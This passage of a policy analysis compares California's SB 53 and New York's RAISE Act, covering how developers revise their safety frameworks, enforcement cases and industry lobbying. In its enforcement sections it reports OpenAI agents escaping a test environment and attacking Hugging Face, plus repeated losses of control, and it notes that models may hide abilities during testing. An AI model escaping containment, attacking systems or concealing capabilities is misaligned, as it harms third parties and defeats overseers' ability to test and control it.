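There was electoral pressure too. In the week of Hochul's rewrite, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. Dayen, who broke the news of the rewrite in The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But supporters of the bill had also raised money for her, including about $250,000 at one event that Bores co-hosted. Her spokesperson said donations had no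 effect on her decisions.

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He said the demand to follow California came from Hochul's office, which he and his colleagues could not persuade.

### The four texts side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law 2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
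|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, besides 10^26 operations | Model cost over $100 million to train | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Required safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Those in the company's own framework | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Those in the company's own framework |
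| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Express power to seek a court order against violations | Yes | No | Yes | No |

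### Industry pressure or the governors' vetoes

On one reading of this history, industry decided how far the laws could go. California committee staff attributed the September cuts to opposition concerns, and Hochul gave Tech:NYC the alignment it had publicly requested. Both final laws also stay close to what the major developers had promised voluntarily.

But the industry was divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the trade associations opposed it, and the RAISE Act's fiercest opponents wanted no law at all. Hochul's first draft may have gone further than some of the lobbyists intended. Sources told Lapowsky (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that Tech:NYC had said in negotiations that it preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's. The group declined to comment.

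The alternative reading is that the governors set the limit and only a weaker law could be enacted. The evidence for this is strong in the case of the ban on dangerous models, which both legislatures passed and both governors blocked. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener had good reason to expect the governor to veto another bill with a ban.

The veto threat explains the missing audits less well. New York's legislators dropped their audit requirement before Hochul had any formal role. In California, Newsom's experts had recommended independent assessment, and he signed bills on independent audits in 2026. In 2025, he might well have accepted an audit requirement that would not begin for more than four years. But his administration took part in the negotiations, so it may have been the side that wanted the requirement removed.

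It's also uncertain how close Hochul came to vetoing the bill. In October 2025, insiders told Transformer that a veto was unlikely, especially since California now had a law. By December, City & State's sources thought a veto was likely if she refused to compromise on her rewrite, but she eventually compromised.

New York's legislators could legally have kept the stronger act. Hochul had signed the June text, and MultiState notes that no formal rule requires a legislature to pass the chapter amendments it has agreed to. No New York legislature has ever tested this. Hochul negotiates changes to roughly one in seven of the bills she receives, so breaking the agreement could have put many other bills at risk, and legislators were unwilling to take that risk.

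The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. The bans were dropped because of the governors, while pressure from opponents is the more likely cause of SB 53's lower penalties and narrower incident definitions. In New York, the industry lost in the legislature but got much of what it wanted from the governor.

SB 53 made that easier. In 2024, Newsom had no other state's frontier AI law to offer in place of SB 1047. A year later, Tech:NYC could present California's text as the reasonable standard, and Hochul could weaken the RAISE Act while still signing an AI safety law. Bores drew the opposite lesson from the deal. *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025) quotes him as saying it had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling". New York did exceed California's law, with faster reports, more detailed frameworks and closer oversight,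 but it added no limits on the models themselves.

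## When the legal standard is the developer's own document

With the bans on dangerous releases gone, the most demanding requirement in both laws is that a large frontier developer follow its own framework. The state enforces the framework, but the developer writes it and can change it.

### The rule on changes

A company may change its framework at any time. After a "material modification", the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires it to publish the new text "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". No official has to approve the change. The act sets no standard for the justification, so a company could weaken a safeguard on the grounds that its competitors operate without one.

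*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the act does not define "material". The company is therefore the first to judge whether a change is important enough to need a justification.

The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change, so a new rule could apply before the public has seen it. A company might adopt a weaker framework on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and publish the new text on 31 March. This would be risky because the company's website would still show the old framework when the model came out, and any statement in the meantime implying that the old rules still applied could count as misleading. The act does not specify which version binds the company in the interval.

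A framework has to describe how the company updates it, including what triggers an update, and this requirement could slow a rewrite. If the framework required board approval for every change, skipping the board would violate it. But the company also writes the update procedure and could choose an easier one.

### Rewriting a promise to halt

Suppose a company has promised in its framework to stop training any model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided, until the company meets a specified security standard. Tests now show that its newest model is close to having this ability. The security work is months behind schedule, and a rival is about to release a similar model. The table shows how SB 53 would treat the company's options.

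| What the company does | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Keeps training while the model is still below the threshold | Lawful |
| Replaces the promise to halt with a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" before the model reaches the threshold, and publishes the new text with reasons within 30 days | Lawful |
| Gives competition from the rival as its only reason | Lawful, if that is the real reason |
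| Publishes the new text without reasons, or after 45 days | Violation |
| Says that the security work is finished when it knows otherwise | Violation (false statement) |
| Crosses the threshold, keeps training, and rewrites the promise a week later | Violation during that week |
| Rewrites the promise but tells customers that it would still halt | Violation (false statement) |

No court has yet tested these readings. If they are right, the same training run could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the company edited a document first. Editing the document would not have helped under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or the ban in New York's June 2025 bill, because a court would have judged the danger itself.

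Sometimes a company can adjust its safeguards without rewriting its framework. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to do this if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, so an adjustment made on those grounds would comply with the framework.

In April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Meta made a change similar to the one in the example. It had previously said it would not release a model that testing placed in its "high" risk category. The new version lets Meta release such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level and withstand deliberate attacks. Meta openly describes the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its change log. Zhu classes the change as a weakening, but a mixed one, because the new text also requires better evidence about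 the safeguards.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

The best-known rewrite is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026. In the previous version, Anthropic had promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had adequate security against theft of the model's weights.

Version 3.0 makes the promise to stop conditional on Anthropic being ahead. The company commits to delaying development as needed if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment ends once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.

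Anthropic announced the change and said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", along with an account of what the whole industry would need to do together. It also said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of risk, which is the lawful order of events in the example above.

SB 53 may not have applied to the pause promise at all. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Zhu, its section on updates follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. If this is the framework the act requires, the pause promise may never have been legally binding, and Anthropic may have had no legal duty to give reasons for dropping it.

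The Attorney General could argue otherwise. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. The act also bans a company from making false statements about catastrophic risk in any document. But a company with two documents can at least argue that only one binds it.

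Separating the documents lets a company make ambitious voluntary promises without risking a penalty for each one, so the law does less to discourage them. But the state may then be enforcing the less ambitious text. For example, Anthropic's old policy described plans for independent validation of risk assessments, sample-based audits of security controls, and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. The nearest equivalent is in the compliance framework, which says more briefly that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

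Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times since December. The first revision came on 2 March, six days after the new scaling policy, and changed the risk tiers in all four risk categories. The July version includes a change log, which SB 53 does not require. But when Zhu collected the documents, the website that hosts the framework no longer had the three earlier versions, so readers could not check the log against them. SB 53 does not expressly require companies to keep old versions online.

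### The incentive to be vague

If a company promises to halt training when a model scores above 60% on a named test and then continues, the Attorney General can easily show that it broke its promise. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is very hard to enforce, so once a broken promise can lead to a penalty, a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer wording. A law meant to make frameworks more reliable could therefore make them less informative than they were as voluntary documents.

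Many frameworks were vague before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most qualified important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The study also notes that it is unclear what would legally count as a company violating its own framework.

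These scores should be interpreted with care, because nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry and the study measured what companies had written, not what they did. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the companies could have been more specific. The study shows that California gave legal force to documents that were already hard to enforce, but it came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made frameworks vaguer.

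Supporters of the law reasonably reply that companies must publish their frameworks, so researchers and journalists can compare them, and a company with evasive promises will look bad next to a rival with clear ones. A vague framework also doesn't protect a company that makes false claims elsewhere, such as saying that it monitors all its agents when it does not. The act requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which might help the Attorney General against a company that relied on a strained reading of its own framework.

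Revisions since January 2026 give the critics some support. In February, Microsoft changed its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. It attributed the new schedule to "regulatory obligations" in its change log. SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both require a review once a year. The commitment is minor, but Microsoft clearly lowered a voluntary standard to the legal minimum.

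In June, Elon Musk's company xAI dropped a numerical limit from its framework. The old version allowed xAI to release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version uses a general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable. But Google DeepMind had made a similar change in September 2025, before SB 53 became law. It had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, and it removed the figure and the dates. Companies evidently have reasons other than SB 53 to avoid precise numbers.

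### How much readers can see

The reply about public comparison depends on readers noticing when a framework changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested this in September 2026. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 versions in total, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how strongly it bound the company. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

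For eight of the twelve revisions, the company had published such an account. These revisions contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That something of this kind had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% silent changes combines the last two rows, which makes it a strict measure. Anyone could still find the silent changes by comparing the old and new texts, but Anthropic's version 3.0 shows why few people would. The company's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained the end of the unilateral pause at length, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by this measure. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

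When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, these weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference nearly disappears if only changes that the company's account never mentioned count as silent. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but are less likely to explain a weakening clearly.

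Zhu's method has weaknesses. Claude models did much of the coding, although their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. No human other than Zhu independently checked the results. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The rates also exclude five smaller Anthropic revisions for which the company had published marked-up copies showing every edit.

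SB 53 has not visibly reduced the share of changes made silently, which was 60% in the three revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67% in the five after it. These are too few revisions to establish a trend. The law may require the wrong disclosure, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Most silent changes are therefore probably lawful. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction.

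Zhu's data include one possible violation of SB 53. He found no explanation for xAI's revision of June 2026, which contained 44 material changes, 24 of them weakenings. The law had been in force for six months by then. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the revision as a whole was material in the act's sense, the company should have published a justification by the end of July. However, Zhu measured disclosure rather than legal compliance, and his definition of "material" applies to individual commitments, while the act's applies to the whole framework.

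The act does, however, require large frontier developers to publicly justify changes like the one Meta made to its framework in March 2025. Meta replaced the file without changing the version number, and the new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. At the time, California law did not require Meta to explain the change.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

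OpenAI faced the first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the act took effect. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, the level below "Critical". In its framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

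OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes.

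Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubts before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) does not settle whether the model can operate alone. It describes the model as suited to "long-running tasks" but also says that users can steer it while it works, and a model that works for hours under supervision may not be able to operate alone.

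The episode illustrates the incentive to be vague, since the ambiguity of OpenAI's promise became part of its defence. OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute without changing the model or its safeguards, by adding the autonomy condition to its framework the day before the release and publishing the new text with a reason for the change.

Even with a clear promise, it would have been hard to prove whether OpenAI had kept it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has an ability but cannot rule out a hidden one. A model that concealed the ability during testing would produce the same results as a model without it. If they are right, both the Attorney General and OpenAI would struggle to prove whether OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy was correct.

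The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. There appears to have been no public action on the allegation as of early December 2026.

### Enforcement since January 2026

Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown he is willing to act against AI companies. In February, he said his office was adding in-house expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). At the end of September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

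By then Bonta was already investigating the year's most serious incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had formally demanded information from OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November.

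The allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models and of failing to follow its own internal policies. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has withheld details of these incidents from investigators. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

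Yet the two laws cited at the head of the complaint, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, are much older and more general than SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. He wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky testing, but SB 53 gives him only a civil penalty against a company that breaks its framework. SB 53 would also require him to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of deaths or damage, or to show that the policies OpenAI broke were part of its framework. A public nuisance claim avoids these questions. At his press conference, Bonta described the law as a simple rule: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".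 This is the kind of substantive mandate that SB 53 left out, and companies can't revise it.

The lawsuit supports the view that these laws set a floor in one respect. OpenAI can't answer the suit by showing that it complied with SB 53. If Bonta wins, California will have a court-made standard for testing dangerous models on top of the disclosure rules. But that standard would come mainly from laws much older than SB 53.

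No penalty or lawsuit based mainly on SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. This is only weak evidence that companies are complying or that the law is ineffective. Investigations are often confidential, as are the incident reports companies send to the state, and the first official summaries of those reports are not due until January 2027. No court has yet decided what counts as a material change, which of a company's documents is its framework, or how to read an ambiguous promise.

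## What developers, critics and legislators expected the laws to lead to

Almost everyone who supported SB 53 or the RAISE Act described it as a beginning, but they expected different things to follow. New York's sponsors looked forward to further laws. OpenAI hoped that other states would copy California's law, which would spread its requirements without making them stricter. In 2025 Anthropic called for gradual improvements, and a year later it called for much tougher rules.

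### Anthropic

Two months before it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. The proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), presents such rules as "interim steps" while governments, companies and academics develop safety standards and evaluation methods, a process that could take months or years. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because tests go out of date within months. It wanted the first requirements to be light and to change as experts agreed on good practice.

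Anthropic's proposal resembles SB 53 in most respects, including a public safety framework, a system card for each model and a ban on lying about compliance. But Anthropic suggested thresholds for coverage of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The spending test could have covered large start-ups without revenue, which both final laws mostly exempt.

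Anthropic said in July that disclosure could give policymakers "the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted", but it did not say that stricter rules should follow. It also wanted to prevent companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

Anthropic's September endorsement went a little further, calling SB 53 "a strong regulatory foundation" and naming three things to improve. Anthropic said that the law might miss some powerful models because it used computing power to decide which ones to cover, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. New York soon moved towards the second and third by requiring frameworks to describe safeguards "in detail" and giving its new office the power to write rules. None of the three changes would limit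 how dangerous a model may be or bring back the independent audits that legislators had just removed.

Anthropic supported the bill mainly on competitive grounds, arguing that without it developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Its own conduct soon tested this argument. In February 2026, the company gave up its unconditional promise to pause training but kept the disclosure.

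Anthropic went from criticizing the RAISE Act to supporting it as the bill became weaker. In June 2025, Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads its policy work, called key definitions overly broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Clark also thought state bills should focus narrowly on transparency. Bores replied that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training. By December, after Hochul's rewrite, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the act and welcomed having similar laws in two large states, Andrews reported. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Clark had also complained about.

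Anthropic said throughout that it would prefer a federal standard. In June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a congressional proposal to freeze state AI laws for ten years. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard instead, which could supersede state laws. The Senate rejected the freeze by 99 votes to 1. Amodei later explained that the freeze would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". Anthropic therefore opposed blocking state laws without a federal rule to replace them, but in 2025 it was open to a federal transparency law that would serve as a ceiling on state regulation.

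### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI wanted to limit what states added to other governments' rules. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, its head of global affairs, Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as complying with its requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for national security risks. He argued that such bodies can carry out tests that a state can't, including those that need sensitive information.

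OpenAI (2025) also warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures could produce a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation without improving safety. It compared this risk to the effect of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which made it much harder to build housing in the state.

If California had accepted this proposal in full, the legislature might have found it hard to tighten the law later. OpenAI had already committed to working with the federal centre and announced it would sign the European code, so it could have met even a stricter California requirement without doing anything more. Legislators adopted only a small part of the proposal, a federal route for incident reports.

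OpenAI later took a similar position in New York, where it pressed Hochul to match California's model instead of exceeding it, according to the legal website Terms.Law (2026). Lehane's idea was that states would mirror one another until they had created a national standard without Congress. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Lehane called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction" but repeated that OpenAI would prefer a federal law. Tech:NYC (2025), the trade group that had asked for alignment, also welcomed the act because it largely followed California's law.

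In 2025, OpenAI saw SB 53 as the standard for other states to match. This looks like a political ceiling, but OpenAI may not have wanted the standard to stay fixed. States can also raise their requirements together, and OpenAI later supported Illinois's audit law.

Meta and Google said less. After Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Google does not seem to have endorsed the bill while it was before the legislature. California State Assembly committee staff named no frontier developer other than Anthropic as a supporter.

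### The sponsors

Supporters of these laws use the word "floor" to mean either a minimum standard for companies or a starting point for later regulation. Bores used it in the first sense in October 2025, when he told Transformer that government should "set a basic floor of safety" and hold every company to it. That minimum could also be the most the law ever requires, if no legislature raises it.

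In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores argued that companies need a regulatory floor. Suppose Company A spends six months testing a model while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it tests its next model for only three months, and later models for two and then one. Bores compared the RAISE Act to New York's cybersecurity laws, which require companies to protect customers' data and report breaches. He wrote that the Attorney General had won cases under those laws and that Wall Street firms had not moved to Delaware.

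This argument fits the bill that legislators passed in June better than the amended act that became law. New York's cybersecurity laws require reasonable security, and the June bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the amended act, Company A can still cut its testing to three months if its framework allows this, and it can rewrite the framework if it doesn't. Customers and journalists may notice and object, but the act doesn't stop the race that Bores described.

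After Hochul signed the act, Bores used "floor" in the other sense, saying the law had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like" and laid a foundation for legislative action in later years, Andrews reported. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) quotes him calling SB 53 "merely a first step" and accusing some in industry of presenting it as the ceiling. Gounardes spoke more as if the main work was done, calling the result "the strongest law in the country". Neither sponsor named a measure that should come next in their joint press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

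Gounardes and Bores would both have preferred a federal law but saw little prospect of one. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag these days". Bores said that the best version of the law was the one that existed.

After the veto of SB 1047, California Senator Scott Wiener was careful not to present SB 53 as a first step toward broader regulation. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* stressed that it created no new liability for harm caused by AI. But one supporter quoted there, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, expected the disclosures to provide evidence for later policy decisions. Another, the UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that the law demanded less of AI companies than of sandwich shops.

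In the TechCrunch interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener said he had no faith in the federal government to pass meaningful AI safety rules. He thought the technology industry had captured the Trump administration, so states had to step in.

### The governors

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while the country had no federal framework. If Congress adopted national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", he wrote, California would need to align its law with them so that companies did not face conflicting duties. He said the legislature should do this "while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

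Newsom was therefore treating the law as a floor for Congress, but he did not ask California's own legislators to build on it. The phrase "high bar" is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that the bill "does a little, not enough". The three leaders of his expert group described the act more modestly, saying in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

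Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) suggested that SB 53 might inspire other states and so put new pressure on Congress. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* described the law as a possible sign of more transparency laws to come, because broader state AI bills had struggled against industry resistance. These were mainly predictions that the idea would spread, and they were correct. They did not settle whether other states would copy the requirements as they stood or use them as a starting point for stricter ones.

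In October, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called SB 53 "a small step" that laid a foundation, and expected Newsom's signature to make it politically easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act. It also thought she might ask for amendments to bring the two laws closer together, which would help answer the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of laws. In December, Hochul signed the act and secured such amendments. Most of the text came from California's law, but she wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation".

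Governor Hochul's decision to sign the RAISE Act still took some political courage. Eight days earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order that warned states against regulating AI, and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes her signature as an apparent act of defiance. Matching California's law made the RAISE Act easier to defend against such an attack. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the act harmonised with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork.

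This defence creates a problem for people who want stricter laws, because a state that goes further than SB 53 strengthens the argument that Congress must step in to end the confusion, whereas a state that copies it weakens that argument. The threat of preemption can therefore act as a political ceiling even if Congress never passes a preemption law.

### Critics from both directions

Safety advocates worried that legislators would stop too soon. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, applauded both laws but told Andrews that they should be "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation". Americans for Responsible Innovation was more worried that SB 53 would become the federal standard.

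Even some of the laws' defenders made arguments that supported the complaint that the laws locked in existing practice. Encode, which campaigned for the RAISE Act, answered the claim that the bill would drive developers out of New York by saying its requirements were "largely consistent with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". This is a good reply to a company that threatens to leave, but in making it Encode also conceded that the bill would have required fairly little beyond what responsible developers had already promised.

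The New Republic was suspicious of how California arrived at its law. One of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, Fei-Fei Li, runs a $1 billion start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of AI regulation. The connection is a legitimate concern, but it explains little about SB 53's weaknesses, because Li's group recommended more outside scrutiny than the legislature adopted.

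Opponents of regulation thought even these laws demanded too much. In June 2025, AI Alliance (2025), a group of open-source developers and researchers, told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE bill would undermine the state as a centre of AI innovation. The Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill had no "concrete benefit to public welfare", Transformer reported. Leading the Future, the political fund that campaigned against Bores, called the bill an example of uninformed and bureaucratic state laws that would slow American progress and help China. All three attacked the stronger June version, but the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 53 even after the September cuts.

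Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to state regulation of AI in general. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he told Congress that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, so differing state rules can hold back the whole market. He argued that some state laws may be unconstitutional because they burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the state's residents, and that Congress should not wait for the courts to decide which ones.

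David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks and Bores disagreed about whether more regulation would be good, but both thought the first state laws could lead to it.

The opponents' fears are modest evidence against the view that the laws set a ceiling. Trade associations that were confident SB 53 would hold off stricter rules would have had a reason to welcome it, though they might still have preferred no law at all.

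### What a company's support shows

Critics often argue that the laws must be a ceiling because the companies accepted them. They infer a company's motive from its support, and then infer from that motive what legislators will do later.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote, when an endorsement could still help the bill. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta praised it only after Newsom had signed it. A company gains little by attacking a law already in place, so praise at that stage is very weak evidence of its motives.

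The simplest explanation for early support is that the laws were easy to comply with, and much of the evidence fits it. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers the same about the later Illinois bill, because companies would not have endorsed it if they expected compliance to be onerous. But a law that is easy to comply with can still be a floor, since a legislature that wants to start with a modest minimum will naturally require what careful companies already do, and it can raise the minimum later.

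A company may also want to bind its rivals. Anthropic said so fairly openly when it praised the bill for creating "a level playing field". It also had the highest score in the December 2025 assessment of safety frameworks, so it stood to gain if the public compared them. The rivals it could hope to restrain were other large developers, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both exempt companies below $500 million in revenue from most of their duties. The laws therefore fit poorly with a common version of this theory, that big companies use regulation to keep start-ups out.

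Fear of stricter rules fits OpenAI's conduct in New York, where the alternative to California's text was a bill that banned dangerous releases and set penalties ten times as high. It fits Anthropic's conduct less well, because Anthropic opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws. The freeze would have protected the company from every stricter state bill without imposing any new duties, so a company that mainly wanted such protection should have supported it.

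Of the motives a developer might have had for supporting the laws, sincere belief is the hardest to establish. By 2026, Anthropic was asking for more than the laws it had endorsed. Its head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that the transparency bills of 2025 were "a really important start" but that transparency and self-reporting were no longer sufficient for the most powerful systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic supported SB 53 to prevent further regulation. But a company gives up very little by publishing a proposal, and models had become far more capable after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so its views may have changed.

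OpenAI's change of position is even harder to interpret. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

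A company that has already paid for such safeguards loses little if the state requires them, while its competitors may have to spend heavily to catch up. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expanded rules could become a "moat" around established developers, especially if the rules later applied to smaller companies. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often cannot. The request could also help OpenAI repair its reputation after the attack.

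A company can endorse a law for any of several motives, so it is more useful to ask how it would behave in situations where those motives would lead to different actions.

| Motive for support | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | The company opposes the next bill that would change its own practice | It backs such a bill when the bill could well pass |
| Binding rivals | It asks for duties that it already meets and its rivals do not | It asks for duties on which it lags behind them |
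| Fear of stricter rules | It loses interest once the threat of a stricter law recedes | It keeps asking for rules when nobody is pressing for them |
| Sincere belief | It accepts real costs, and its private requests match its public ones | Its lobbyists quietly try to weaken bills that it praises in public |

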